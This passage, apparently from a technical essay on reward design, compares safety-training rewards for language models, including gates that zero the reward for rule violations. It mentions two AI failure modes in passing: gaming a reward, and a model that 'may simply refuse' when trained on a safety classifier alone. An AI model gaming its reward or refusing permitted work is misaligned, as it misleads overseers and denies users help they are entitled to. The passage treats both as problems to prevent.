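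The team compared this method with training on when to refuse, using two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers rated 90% of responses from the model trained with this method safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its failures were also less severe. The two training methods differed in more than the reward, so the comparison doesn't show that a product is better than a penalty or a gate. It also concerns failures that are common on these prompts, since reviewers rated about a tenth of responses unsafe. A product can reduce common failures, but the example above suggests that it would do little to reduce a 1% risk to 0.01%.

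Other systems add up scores but use a gate to limit the reward when a response fails certain requirements. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the checklist score by 0 if a response violates any rule against gaming the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives 0 if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, which allows for some error by the judge. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses a softer gate, letting a smoothed geometric mean of the essential scores control how much the other scores can add.

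A safety classifier can also supply the reward directly. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a model trained on the classifier's verdict alone may simply refuse, so the report's reward adds a helpfulness score and a term that discourages refusals.

The support company could reasonably estimate one probability that an answer meets all the ordinary bars, then subtract a penalty for the risk of disclosure, with a floor. Neither the probability nor the penalty can establish that disclosures are as rare as one in 10,000. A separate program that checks each finished answer for another account's payment details would reduce the risk without relying on the scorer's probabilities near 1.
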